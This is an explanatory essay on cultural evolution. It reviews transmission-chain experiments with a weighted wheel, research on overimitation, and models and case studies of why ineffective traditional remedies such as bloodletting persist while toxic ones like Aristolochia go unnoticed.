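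Derex told Scientific American that people with such a theory "get stuck with a partially correct solution", and the article raises the possibility that teaching sometimes holds back innovation. His team also expects, but did not test, that the problem is worse for tools with many interacting features, where knowing one feature well could not make up for ignoring the others.

The result does not show that explanations are useless in general. The explanations in this task came from novices who had rolled a wheel five times. The six people who inherited a complete theory did build compact, slightly unbalanced wheels, which is the right kind of design, but six people are too few to show how much the theory helped. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that reasons are most valuable when materials or surroundings change and a learner has to adapt the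 technique, but here the wheel always rolled down the same track.

### Did understanding really stay the same?

Olivier Morin, who, with Hugo Mercier, questioned Henrich's account of manioc, called the wheel study "very clever and flawlessly executed" but did not think it refuted the view that people improve their tools by reasoning. He told Scientific American that "learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques," and pointed out that the students had avoided settings that would make the wheel worse in every respect.

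Derex and his colleagues also noticed that, in both versions of the experiment, participants mostly built wheels whose centre of mass lay at the axle or above it on the downhill side, where it helps most. They accepted that the hunches behind these choices "certainly accelerated" the improvement. They could not tell whether the hunches came from an inborn sense of physics, from experience with similar objects or from school, although students of physics and engineering did no better on the test than anyone else. People can evidently search in a sensible direction without being able to predict which of two wheels will be faster.

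François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon objected that one of the test's three answers, "no difference", was never correct, as they explain in their account of the dispute, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. Participants who expected each answer to be right about equally often might have chosen it for a third of the questions and lost those points whatever they knew. The team built its own wheel, wrote two new 24-question tests without that option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. This time, participants' understanding improved along with the wheel's speed.

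Osiurak's group then ran chains in which participants received only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels, and published the results in *Science Advances* in 2022 as *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*. Speed and understanding again rose together, and the solutions became more alike over the generations. The researchers concluded that learners use what they can see to work out the rest for themselves, rather than merely copying, and that they arrive at similar wheels because they reason in similar ways.

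Neither finding shows what caused the improvement. The wheel has a small region of best designs, so any chain that keeps its faster wheels will move towards that region even if nobody reasons about the design. People at the end of a chain also work with better wheels, and may learn from them what a fast wheel looks like. Their understanding could therefore be a result of the improvement and contribute little to it.

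*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third run of the experiment, with 90 people in 18 chains in Gothenburg. It also left out the "no difference" option. Wheel speed rose as before, but test scores rose only slightly, and people who built faster wheels did not score higher. The flawed option is therefore unlikely to be the only reason Derex's scores stayed flat.

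The Gothenburg team also had people write theories, and scored each one from 0 to 4 for how correctly it described inertia and the centre of mass. Scores improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues take this as evidence that participants came to understand the wheel and that the ten-pair test did not detect this understanding. They argue that participants practise building wheels, whereas the test involves comparing wheels designed by someone else.

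Their criticism of the test is reasonable, but the theories are an imperfect measure of understanding too. Everyone after the first person read the previous participant's theory before writing their own. They could improve on it by copying the good part and adding a phrase, much as they could improve a wheel by copying its settings and moving one weight. The theories got worse in the fifth generation, which the researchers attribute to a loss of motivation, since the last participants knew that nobody would read what they wrote.

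### Improvement when there is nothing to understand

All these experiments test whether understanding goes along with speed, which leaves the causes open. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex varied how much there was to understand. They recruited 900 people online for two experiments and put them into chains of five, with 30 chains in each of three conditions per experiment. They thank an editor and two anonymous reviewers in the manuscript, which does not appear to have been published in a journal yet.

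All the participants had the same four controls with 12 positions each, and earned up to 40 pence per attempt. In one condition they set the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. In another they saw only four sliders and were not told about a wheel, but each combination paid what the matching wheel would have paid, so they could still learn that moving a certain slider usually helped. In the last condition the researchers shuffled the payoffs, so each combination had a fixed reward unrelated to its position, and participants could improve only by finding a good combination by chance and keeping it.

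The shuffled chains still improved. In the first experiment, their average payoff rose by about 1.3 pence per generation, compared with 1.6 for the people with meaningful sliders and 1.2 for those who saw the wheel. This is the clearest evidence available that a chain of people can improve its results without causal reasoning, because such reasoning could not have helped the shuffled chains.

The kayak, though, improved by small steps because a slightly altered kayak performs much like the original, so each generation could build on the last. In the shuffled condition, a good combination gives no clue about how similar ones will perform, so a chain can keep a lucky find but can't develop it. This condition therefore shows that keeping the best result raises the average, but it is weaker evidence that the same process would produce a complicated design with many parts that work together.

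Causal structure helped in the first experiment, where people with meaningful sliders earned about 11 pence more per attempt than those with shuffled ones. They had most of this advantage from the start, when they had inherited nothing. Saral and colleagues traced it to a liking for symmetry. In every condition, beginners tended to set all four controls at the same distance from the centre. On this wheel such settings always rolled and paid 22.6 pence on average, whereas only about a third of the others rolled, and they paid 8.4 pence on average. A preference for symmetry could therefore have produced the early advantage without any understanding of cause and effect.

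In the second experiment, the researchers removed this advantage by making one weight twice as heavy as the others and asking for the slowest wheel that would still reach the bottom. All three conditions improved again. Participants with meaningful sliders still earned more than those with shuffled ones, but only by about 4 pence, and the benefit came mainly in the first three generations.

Improvement levelled off because the slowest wheels that still roll are close in design to wheels that don't roll at all, which earn nothing. A rough idea such as "put the weight on the uphill side" leads people quickly to the right area, but it doesn't distinguish an excellent wheel from one that stays still. Late participants often began with worse results than they had inherited. At that stage improvement depends more on somebody noticing and keeping a lucky change, which is more likely when more people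 are trying. These chains had only one person per generation, who saw only two earlier settings.

The people who could see the wheel earned no more than those with plain sliders. They started more sensibly, with unbalanced wheels that sped up in the first experiment and slowed down in the second. But they also spread their early attempts more widely, and by the final generation the slider users had found the same regions without knowing a wheel was involved. This counts against Osiurak's emphasis on a special ability to reason about physical objects. The result may not hold for every tool. Derex and his colleagues originally chose a wheel because Western students understand its dynamics badly, and physical intuition might help more with sharpening a spear.

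### Bow-makers and a lifetime of practice

The participants in Gothenburg spent 20 to 35 minutes on the task and never touched the wheel, and many did not notice at first that a real wheel was in front of them. Högberg and colleagues argue that such an experiment reveals little about people who grow up handling their tools and depend on them for food. Understanding might come with years of practice that no laboratory can provide.

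Hadza bow-makers in Tanzania spend years making bows and hunting with them, yet Harris, Boyd and Wood found in interviews that the older men understood bows no better than the younger ones. The interview questions were much like those in the wheel test, so this result is a field counterpart to the flat scores in Derex's experiment.

In a commentary on the study, *Cultural evolution* (2021), Henrich agrees with Boyd that partial understanding can be enough. That is compatible with bow-makers having worked out some features by reasoning and copied the rest.

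Knowing separate facts about bows may also be of limited use. Saral and colleagues describe a change to the bowstring that makes the arrow faster but also increases vibration, making the bow worse overall. A bow-maker could answer a question about speed correctly and still make a poor bow if he acted on that answer alone. Someone who copies a good bow gets a workable balance between speed and vibration without needing to know that the two conflict.

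Researchers could compare how close the bow's features are to the best possible design. If the features the men understood are closer than the ones they did not, reasoning has probably improved those features. If the poorly understood features are just as close, copying and selection probably account for most of the bow's improvement. The comparison would be imperfect, because features that are easy to get right may also be easier to understand.

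### Copying every step

Each generation can keep the improvements made by earlier ones. Anthropologists and psychologists call this the ratchet, after the device that lets a wheel turn in only one direction. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach* summarises the ratchet hypothesis, in which accurate copying preserves a technique until somebody improves it.

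People cannot always learn a technique by seeing only the finished product. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, children between four and a half and six built towers as tall as they could after looking at the towers of the two previous children, but did no better than children who had seen no towers. Adults can learn more from a finished object because they can work backwards to the method. But *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study of basket-making, adds that this becomes less plausible when the object gives no clue to how it was made. For example, a piece of manioc bread does not show that the dough rested for two days.

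Derex and Boyd found something similar in their experiments in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*. Players combined resources on a computer to make items. Those who could see which combination had produced an item reproduced it easily, while those who had only part of the information had to guess the rest. Passing on the procedure spared the next player from rediscovering it.

A learner who sees the whole procedure still has to decide which parts to copy. Chimpanzees mostly skip the useless steps in puzzle-box experiments on overimitation, but Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten found in 2005 that this depends on what they can see. An adult first poked a stick into a hole in the top of a box, which achieved nothing because a barrier inside kept the stick from the reward. She then opened a door in the front and took the reward out. When the box was opaque, young chimpanzees copied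 both steps. When it was transparent and they could see the barrier, they tended to skip the poking and go straight to the door. Children aged three and four copied both steps with either box.

The chimpanzees' strategy of skipping steps that visibly do nothing seems better for the transparent box, but it works only if the learner can see what each step does. A Tukanoan girl watching her mother grate and rest manioc cannot see this. The chimpanzees couldn't either when the box was opaque, and they too copied everything. Children who copy every step even when the box is transparent will also copy the essential steps of procedures whose workings only seem obvious, while a learner who relied on what she could see would leave something out.

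Derek Lyons and colleagues proposed in 2007 that children do this because they think an adult's deliberate actions are necessary, and revise their idea of how the object works to fit. That would explain why a direct warning does not stop them. Other psychologists think children copy mainly for social reasons, to do things the way the people around them do. If Lyons is right, faithful copying can give people false beliefs about causes, and a good demonstration may leave a learner more sure of a less accurate explanation. If the motive is social, children may know that the poking does nothing and do it anyway.

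Learners who overimitate may still be reasoning about what they copy. People watching others make tools, or teach how to make them, recruit the brain network that supports technical reasoning, according to *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*. This suggests that they try to make sense of what they see, but it doesn't show that they find the right explanation. Most of the students who wrote theories about the wheel did not find it.

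Copying everything preserves useless steps as reliably as necessary ones. If a recipe has five steps and only two make the food safe, a cook who cannot tell them apart and drops one at random has a two-in-five chance of dropping an essential one. If each useless step takes only a few minutes a day, she may be wise to keep all five. Her daughter will then learn all five, but seeing her mother perform every step faithfully will not show her which two matter.

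Perfect copying would also prevent improvement. In the wheel experiment, a participant who only repeated the best inherited setting would have passed on the same speed. The wheels got faster because participants changed the settings they inherited, learned within half a minute whether the change had helped, and could undo it if it had not. A cook can do the same with a step that affects the taste of her bread, but not with one that only prevents an illness that develops slowly.

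## Traditional medicine and results that are hard to see

A practice's visible signal is the set of results that people can notice and act on. Copying improves the practice only as far as this signal tracks the result that matters. Bitterness tracks the poison in a raw manioc root fairly well, so farmers who go by taste also end up safer. Where the signal doesn't track the result that matters, learners still copy whatever has the better signal, and that result may stay the same or get worse.

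People usually judge a medicine by whether patients feel better after taking it. This is a poor guide, because most illnesses end by themselves. Steen (1986), in *From Our Foreign Correspondent*, quotes Carol MacCormack of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine as saying that 90 to 95 per cent of infections heal untreated. This was an offhand figure in a magazine column, but a rough figure is enough to show the problem. Suppose 90 in 100 patients recover untreated. A healer will see 90 recoveries with a useless remedy, 95 with one that saves half of the others, and 85 with one that kills five extra people. A family that nurses a few such patients a year cannot tell these remedies apart.

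Even a worthless remedy can seem to work. People tend to take a remedy when they feel worst, and most of them would have improved from that point anyway (regression to the mean). Expecting help can also ease symptoms (the placebo effect).

### Remedies that passed a test

Some traditional remedies do work. Healers in several parts of the world protected people against smallpox by deliberately giving them a mild infection (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014, *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*). Yoruba healers in West Africa carried smallpox scabs for this, and people in India and China used similar techniques in the seventeenth century. Smallpox was common, often fatal and hard to mistake for anything else, so neighbours had a fair chance of noticing who escaped it in the next epidemic.

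Researchers can use the family tree of plants to test many remedies at once. Related plants often make similar chemicals. If peoples who had little contact with one another use related plants for the same complaints, a likely reason is that each noticed the plants had an effect. Saslis-Lagoudakis, Klitgaard and colleagues (2011), in *The Use of Phylogeny to Interpret Cross-Cultural Patterns in Plant Use*, developed the method on *Pterocarpus*, a group of trees in the pea family. They recorded which species people used for each category of complaint and looked for branches of the family tree with more of those species than expected by chance.

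In 2012 Saslis-Lagoudakis and colleagues studied the evolutionary relationships among about 20,000 plant species from Nepal, New Zealand and the Cape of South Africa, some 1,500 of which people used as medicine. The medicinal species clustered on certain branches of the evolutionary tree, and people in the three regions used related plants for the same kinds of illness. Those branches also held more plants with known drug activity than random samples did. Since the three regions share little history, this is good evidence that people discovered active plants independently.

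The use of related plants by different peoples is weaker evidence that the remedies cured anyone. A plant can affect the body without helping the patient, and related plants often look and taste alike, which may be why different peoples picked them. According to *Phylogenetic patterns suggest frequent multiple origins of secondary metabolites*, researchers who test plants because of their traditional uses often find no useful effect. The paper's own survey of plant chemicals found only a weak tendency for related plants to share them. Ernst, Saslis-Lagoudakis and colleagues (2016) add in *Evolutionary prediction of medicinal properties in the genus Euphorbia L* that the standard categories of use may be too coarse for predicting medicinal properties, because they mostly follow the systems of the human body.

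Artemisinin, now a standard malaria treatment, is the best-known drug to come from a traditional text. In the fourth century the Chinese physician Ge Hong recommended the herb *qinghao* for intermittent fevers. He advised soaking a handful in water, wringing out the juice and drinking it. In 1969 the chemist Tu Youyou joined a secret Chinese military programme to find a new malaria drug. Her group collected some 2,000 traditional recipes and tested about 380 extracts, from around 200 herbs, on infected mice. Most had little effect. An extract of *qinghao* looked promising, but later batches gave weaker results.

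Tu reread Ge Hong's recipe and noticed that it involved no boiling, although healers usually boil their herbs. She suspected that heat destroyed the active substance, so she extracted the plant with ether, which boils at a low temperature. She then removed an acidic portion of the extract that was toxic and did nothing against malaria. In October 1971 the remaining extract cleared the parasites from mice, and then from monkeys. Tu and her colleagues took it themselves to check that it was safe, and in 1972 they gave it to 21 patients, whose fevers and parasite counts fell. They isolated the active compound that year. Chemists later found that two linked oxygen atoms in the compound react with iron that the parasite releases as it digests blood, and that this reaction damages the parasite.

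The old text suggested a plant and gave a clue about how to prepare it, but researchers needed chemistry and trials to work out the rest. The name *qinghao* covers more than one species, and only *Artemisia annua* contains useful amounts of artemisinin. The drug barely dissolves in water, so the juice holds a small and uneven dose. The body also clears it within hours, and parasites can return after a short course, so doctors now combine it with a longer-lasting drug.

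Ge Hong's patients could not have learned much about which remedies worked by watching each other. Malarial fevers typically return every two or three days and subside in between, so almost anything a patient drinks at the height of an attack will seem to work by the next morning, whether or not it affects the parasites. Tu's team could count the parasites under a microscope. The fever cycle may also be why so many of the other recipes survived long enough for Tu to collect them.

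People who rely on traditional remedies can have doubts about them too. *Are we romanticizing traditional knowledge?* (2024) reports that communities who come to accept a field researcher often want to know whether their medicines work, and that the researcher often has no answer. Many plants have never been tested in a suitable experiment, and laboratory results such as antioxidant effects in a test tube have little to do with how people use the plants.

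### A remedy whose harm comes years later

Plants of the genus *Aristolochia* contain aristolochic acid, which damages the kidneys and causes cancer of the urinary tract. Healers in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America have used them since antiquity for complaints including snakebite, swelling and inflammation, according to *Aristolochic Acid-Induced Genotoxicity and Toxicogenomic Changes in Rodents*. As early as 1825, one species was reported to be toxic to humans, but the remedies stayed in use.

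Doctors in Belgium recognised the danger in the early 1990s, when young women who had taken slimming pills rapidly began to lose kidney function. According to *Systematic Overview of Aristolochic Acids*, the pills mistakenly contained *Aristolochia fangchi* instead of the herb *Stephania tetrandra*. *Contribution of biotransformation enzymes to the development of renal injury* reports about 100 Belgian patients, half of whom needed dialysis or a transplant. More than 40 per cent of the patients later developed cancer.

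The Belgian women took the plant by accident, and for a purpose that no tradition had prescribed, so their illness proves that the plant is poisonous but not that ordinary traditional use is harmful. Evidence from Taiwan comes closer to showing that. According to *Latency period of aristolochic acid-induced upper urinary tract urothelial carcinoma*, at least 39 per cent of people there took herbal products containing aristolochic acid between 1997 and 2003. Those who took more had a higher risk of cancer and kidney failure, and many tumours carried a pattern of mutations that the acid leaves in DNA. People in some Balkan villages developed the same diseases after decades of eating bread made from flour contaminated with *Aristolochia* seeds.

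A patient who takes the herb for a swollen leg can see within days whether the swelling goes down. If her kidneys fail years later, the failure is hard to trace to the herb, because she will have consumed thousands of other things since and some neighbours who never took it will have kidney disease too. The Belgian doctors had unusual advantages because their patients were young, the disease was rare at that age and progressed quickly, and the women had all received the same slimming treatment.

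Some of the people interviewed for *Use of traditional medicine for dental care by different ethnic groups*, a study in New Zealand, considered traditional medicine safe because people had used it for so long. Long use is good evidence against quick, common harms, since users would have noticed them, but it is almost no evidence against a cancer that appears years later. Whether a rare harm would show up also depends on how many people have used the medicine.

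*Aristolochia* also shows a limit of comparing plant family trees. People on four continents chose plants from this group, and the plants contain a powerful chemical, so they fit the pattern that Saslis-Lagoudakis and his colleagues took as a mark of real discovery. The pattern is evidence that people noticed an effect on the body, but it doesn't show that the effect was good for them.

### Why so many peoples bled the sick

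Western doctors drew blood from patients for centuries, even though the harm was easier to see, because losing blood weakens people at once. Hong (2023), in *The Cultural Evolution of Medical Technologies*, divides explanations for the cultural success of useless treatments into those based on what people find plausible and those based on flaws in the information that reaches them.

In 2015, Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier argued that bloodletting spread because people everywhere find it intuitively appealing, rather than because it worked or because prestigious ancient physicians recommended it. They found in ethnographic records that many unrelated cultures bled the sick, for different complaints and in different ways. Peoples who had never heard of the Greek physicians cannot have copied them. If bleeding cured some illness, these cultures would probably have agreed on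 which one.

Americans then passed stories along transmission chains, in which each person retold the previous person's version. Stories in which the patient was bled lasted longer than stories with some other common treatments, and a story about an accidental cut could turn into one about bloodletting. This makes it plausible that the idea of bloodletting comes easily to people and is easy to remember. But the participants risked nothing by retelling a story and never saw a patient live or die, so the experiment cannot explain why doctors kept bleeding people after watching the results.

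*Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (Saral, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, which did give people results. The 480 participants fed nine plants in a virtual field with blue, yellow or red nutrients, which cost 2, 6 and 10 units respectively. The best solution was one blue nutrient per plant. Participants were grouped into chains of four generations, with three people in each generation, who tried six solutions and then wrote advice for the next. Half the chains had grey plants. The other half had coloured plants, which let participants match nutrients to plants by colour, though matching made no difference to the score.

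In the grey version, scores rose by about 17 points per generation from around 660. In the coloured version they rose by about 3, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. Many participants in the coloured version gave yellow plants yellow nutrients and mixed blue and red for purple ones, at about five times the cost of the best solution. Healers in many places have similarly treated parts of the body with herbs that look like them.

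Participants with coloured plants followed the highest-scoring adviser 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent in the grey version, so they were not ignoring the evidence. But they tried fewer different solutions, so there was seldom a much better one to follow. The same could happen with bloodletting. If nearly every doctor bleeds patients with fever, there are few unbled patients whose recovery might make anyone reconsider. The experiment covered only four generations, however, so it cannot rule out slow improvement in the coloured version.

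### How a useless remedy can outspread a good one

*From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) presents a model in which a remedy may spread better because it is useless, even if it has no special appeal. The model is based on the observation that people mostly use a remedy while they are ill. Someone who recovers quickly stops using it, and others no longer see it.

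In the simplest version, a sick person tries a remedy and other sick people see it and adopt it at a constant rate. They do not judge whether it works for him, because they cannot easily know whether he has the same illness or would have recovered anyway. He stops displaying the remedy when he recovers, gives it up or dies. Users give up sooner if the remedy seems to do little. The model measures the remedy's spread by *w*, the average number of people one user converts:

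*w* = *k* / (*r* + *g* + *d*)

Here *k* is the number of converts per year of illness, *r* the rate of recovery, *g* the rate at which users give up and *d* the death rate. If *w* is below 1, each user converts fewer than one other person on average, and the remedy dies out.

Tanaka and colleagues start with 12 converts per year of illness and a death rate of 0.024. An untreated illness lasts two months on average, so the recovery rate *r* is 6 per year. A useless remedy leaves *r* at 6, and the formula they chose for the rate of giving up the remedy, *g*, gives 2. Each user then converts 12 / 8.024, or about 1.5 people. A remedy that halves the length of the illness raises *r* to 12. Its users rarely give up, so *g* falls to 0.1, and each converts 12 / 12.124, or about 0.99 people. The useless remedy spreads and the good one slowly disappears, because people display the useless one for about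 six and a half weeks and the good one for about a month.

A remedy can also be too bad to spread. One that halves the rate of recovery raises *g* to about 9, and its users convert only one person each. The researchers set the starting rate of giving up so that a remedy with no effect would do best, so that exact result follows from their choice. More generally, the remedy that spreads best depends on how long the illness lasts untreated. In this version *w* depends only on how long the illness lasts under treatment, and with these numbers a length of two months gives the widest spread. The remedy that spreads best therefore doubles the length of an illness that lasts one month untreated, but is a good remedy for one that lasts six months, cutting it to two.

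However, the result is fragile. The same formulas can be applied to two other situations. In one, people keep recommending a remedy after they recover, at a tenth of the rate they did while ill. In the other, the illness returns about six months after each recovery.

| Average number of converts per user | One illness, remedy seen only while ill | One illness, remedy also seen in health | Recurring illness, remedy seen only while ill |
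|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy halves the rate of recovery | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Remedy does nothing | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Remedy doubles the rate of recovery | 1.0 | 11.3 | 15.4 |

People satisfied with the good remedy keep it for years, so they have far more time to recommend it or use it again. If each of them persuaded even one other person in every ten years of good health, the good remedy would come out ahead. The mechanism therefore works only for illnesses that people have once and remedies that they neither show nor talk about afterwards.

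Tanaka and colleagues accept that conversation could sometimes cancel the effect, but think people rely more on direct experience than on others' reports. They explain that foods and cooking methods are more often effective than medicines because hunger recurs every day and anyone can see who has eaten. They also find it plausible that chimpanzees purge intestinal parasites by swallowing whole leaves, because the parasites recur too.

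They offer little evidence about people. They cite a drink made of rotting snakes for leprosy and the practice of burning the legs of lame horses, but neither example shows that the remedy spread because the illness lasted a long time. Testing the model would require recording how long people display each remedy and how many others adopt it. The researchers also set prestige aside, partly because modern doctors lobby against alternative medicine. That argument doesn't apply to bloodletting, which doctors themselves prescribed.

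### Who gets the credit, and who speaks up

Patients often try several remedies in turn. Hong modelled what happens when they credit the last one they took before recovering. Suppose a good remedy works in five days on average and a poor one in ten, with a standard deviation of two days for each. If people wait eight days before switching, about 93 per cent of those who start with the good remedy recover before then, but only 16 per cent of those who start with the poor one do. When each generation starts with whichever remedy its elders credited, the share crediting the good remedy settles at about 93 per cent. If people wait only four days, most who start with the good remedy switch before it has worked and credit the poor one, and the share falls to 59 per cent. The more people start with the good remedy, the more abandon it too early.

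Hong saw something like this during fieldwork among the Nuosu of south-west China. Many people turned to traditional healing after hospital treatment brought no improvement. They stressed how well the healing had worked and mentioned the hospital only when he asked.

Patients also choose whether to talk about their treatment. De Barra and colleagues compared Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with clinical trials of the diet. After six months, 93 per cent of the reviewers who gave figures reported losing 10 kilograms or more, compared with 27 per cent of participants in one trial. Reviews of herbal and vitamin pills for fertility were skewed in the same way. Of the reviewers who had used a pill for about a month, 53 per cent reported a pregnancy, while 38 per cent of women in a German study conceived in their first cycle without pills. The reviewers should have had a lower pregnancy rate,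 because many had already been trying for a year, whereas the German study excluded couples with known fertility problems.

The most likely reason that results look better in the reviews than in the trials is that people who do well are keener to write. Fake reviews are a less likely cause, since they would probably have come in bursts, and the gap stayed much the same over about 15 years. The reviewers may also have differed from the trial participants, for instance in having more weight to lose or more determination. In a further experiment, people asked to choose a diet mostly picked one with typical Amazon reviews over one whose reviews the researchers had adjusted to match the trials. They responded to how favourable the reviews were, and hardly at all to the number of kilograms lost.

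De Barra and colleagues showed that reporting bias can inflate some remedies' reputations more than others, so the best remedy may not have the best reputation. Suppose 75 in 100 patients improve on each of two remedies. The other 25 stay the same on the first remedy and get worse on the second. If only the patients who get worse keep quiet, listeners hear that three-quarters of people improved on the first remedy and that everyone improved on the second, so the worse remedy gets the better reputation.

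Patients who die cannot report what a treatment did to them. Bloodletting is most dangerous for patients who are already weak, so the survivors a doctor remembered would have been relatively healthy. The practice could have seemed to strengthen patients partly because it killed the frailest.

### Praying for rain in a society that kept records

Written records can preserve the deaths that people forget, but keeping records doesn't guarantee that people will abandon a practice that doesn't work. China had written records for most of its history, yet its people performed rituals to bring rain for millennia. *Magic and Empiricism in Early Chinese Rainmaking* (Hong, Slingerland and Henrich, 2024) argues from historical sources that people performed these rituals to get rain and cared whether it came. Many scholars have instead concluded that the rituals were never really meant to produce rain,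 and served to express beliefs or unite the community.

If so, the users were checking the results, and the method still survived. Hong and colleagues give several reasons. People already believed that spirits governed the weather, which made the rituals plausible. Some rituals would also have appeared to work by chance, because people hold them during droughts, and droughts end. Failures were also less likely than successes to be recorded or passed on. Suppose a district holds rituals in 20 dry spells, and rain follows soon after eight of them. If the scribes record all eight successes and only two of the 12 failures, a later reader will see eight successes in ten rituals.

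Rainmaking is a useful comparison for medicine because some other explanations for apparent success don't apply. Clouds have no placebo response, and everyone can see the weather. A small reporting bias, combined with a good chance of rain, was enough to make the rituals look successful. More records of the same kind would not have corrected that impression, because the scribes needed to note every ritual, successful or not, and the dry spells that ended without one.

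### What the good remedies had in common

Smallpox inoculation, *qinghao*, bloodletting and *Aristolochia* are too few to support firm rules, but both these cases and the models suggest that speed is one of the features that matter. If a remedy acts within hours or days, the patient hasn't yet switched to something else and is more likely to credit the right one. Harm is also easier to trace when it comes quickly, but the harm from *Aristolochia* came too late for patients to blame the herb.

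Whether people can see that a remedy works depends on the size of its effect and on how many patients recover without it. A remedy that halves the deaths from an illness saves 30 people in 100 if the illness kills 60, and one in 100 if it kills two. Villagers might notice the first benefit but would almost certainly miss the second. Smallpox was deadly enough that people could notice when something protected against it. Patients recover untreated from most of the fevers for which doctors drew blood, so people could wrongly credit the bloodletting.

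These features are not enough if people don't hear about the failures. *When Rituals Fail* (2025) mentions charms that people wear to protect themselves from bullets. A bullet acts at once, its effect is large, and hardly anyone hit in the chest recovers without help, so by these standards people should have quickly found out that the charms do nothing. But many wearers are never hit, those who survive a battle can credit the charm, and those who are shot often die and can't tell anyone that it failed.

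## How many trials and generations selection needs, and which failures it can survive

Even if people heard about every failure, including every charm that did not stop a bullet, they might see too few cases to tell a good practice from a slightly worse one, and the better practice might spread too slowly to help them. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much experience a tradition needs.

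### How fast a better practice spreads

Imagine a village with two ways of preparing a root. A share *p* of the villagers use the better way and the rest use the worse one. In each round, every villager looks at one other villager at random and may switch to that person's method. The chance that someone uses the worse method and looks at a user of the better one is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance of the opposite pairing is the same. If people in the first pairing switch with probability *a*, and people in the second with probability *b*, then

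change in *p* per round = *a p*(1 − *p*) − *b p*(1 − *p*) = *s p*(1 − *p*)

where *s* = *a* − *b* is the copying advantage of the better method. An *s* of 0.05 means that, out of a hundred pairings of each kind, five more people move to the better method than move away from it.

Change is slow when almost everyone does the same thing, because users of different methods rarely meet. With *s* at 0.05, a method used by 1 per cent of the village gains a twentieth of a percentage point in the next round, while one used by half the village gains 1.25 points.

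The ratio of people using the better method to people using the worse one grows by a factor of about *e*^*s* in each round. For the better method to spread from 1 to 99 per cent of the village, this ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a 9,801-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so the spread takes about 9.2/*s* rounds, or 184 rounds if *s* is 0.05.

If people learn a practice once, as children, each round takes a generation, or about 25 years, so 184 rounds take about 4,600 years. If they look around and copy again every year, the same change takes 184 years.

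| Copying advantage *s* | Rounds from 1 to 99 per cent | Years, copying once a generation | Years, copying every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 919 | 23,000 | 919 |
| 0.05 | 184 | 4,600 | 184 |
| 0.2 | 46 | 1,150 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 460 | 18 |

A recipe that prevents a disease has no copying advantage if nobody connects the disease with the food. It can still spread if the families who use it raise more children, and *s* is then roughly the proportion of extra children they raise. If resting manioc dough spread this way, and families that rested it raised 1 per cent more children, the habit would have needed about 23,000 years to go from 1 to 99 per cent, which is longer than anyone has farmed. For the habit to spread that far in 10,000 years, those families would have had to raise at least 2 per cent more children.

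The formula also leaves out luck, which matters most at the beginning, when a new method may have only one user. Suppose each user of the old method passes it on to one learner on average, each user of the new method passes it on to 1.05, and the actual numbers vary as they would if learners chose their teachers at random. A new method that starts with one user then has only about a one-in-ten chance of lasting and otherwise dies out early, so several people may have to invent a good method before it catches on.

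### Selection between clans

Practices can also spread because the groups that keep them outlast other groups. In a 1995 paper, *Can group-functional behaviors evolve by cultural group selection?*, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used ethnographers' records of clans in New Guinea to estimate how fast this happens. According to Peter Turchin's summary of their data in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, 18 per cent of clans went extinct in each 25-year generation among the Mae Enga, a highland people with very intense warfare. Rates for the different peoples ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7.

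The spread formula can convert these extinction rates into times if we assume that a custom protects clans completely, so that only clans without it go extinct, and that surviving clans of both kinds are equally likely to replace the extinct ones. The extinction rate then takes the place of *s*. At the median rate, the custom would go from 10 to 90 per cent of clans in about 25 generations, or a little over 600 years. At the lowest rate, it would take nearly 7,000 years. Soltis and his colleagues estimated that a custom that benefits its group would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to become common.

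These are best cases, because real customs rarely protect a clan completely. If clans with the custom went extinct half as often as the others, the change would take about twice as long. Also, a clan usually goes extinct by losing a war, and most of its members then join clans where they have relatives, presumably taking some of their habits with them.

Turchin adds that the extinctions happen at a small scale. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that whole language groups seldom replace one another. He uses this to explain why so much fighting did not produce large states. The small scale also limits which customs warfare between clans can improve. If every clan in a language group keeps the same food taboo, *p* is 1 and the formula gives no change, however many clans disappear.

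Customs can spread much faster if people imitate their more successful neighbours. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* models ordinary imitation in a population divided into groups, and under plausible conditions customs that are good for the group spread quickly. No group has to die out, but people must be able to see that their neighbours are doing better.

### How many cases it takes to notice a small difference

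A village could in principle skip the long wait by keeping count. Suppose that one way of preparing a food makes 1 per cent of people ill and another makes 2 per cent ill. Statisticians usually accept a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference that isn't there, and want at least an 80 per cent chance of finding one that is. On those terms, for two risks *r*₁ and *r*₂, the number of cases needed on each side is about

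*n* = 7.85 × [*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)] / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the two chosen error rates. With risks of 1 and 2 per cent, *n* is about 2,300. It is this large because the illnesses are rare. Among 2,300 people on each side, we would expect 23 illnesses with the safer method and 46 with the other. With only 100 on each side, the expected numbers are one and two, and chance could easily reverse the order.

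Large risks are much easier to compare than small ones. Detecting that a treatment cuts the death rate from 60 to 30 per cent takes about 40 patients with the treatment and 40 without, so a village could learn it from one bad epidemic. Telling a risk of one in a thousand from two in a thousand takes about 23,500 cases in each group. If a village had ten pregnancies a year, and half the women ate a suspect food while half avoided it, it would need about 460 years to tell a 1 per cent risk from a 2 per cent risk.

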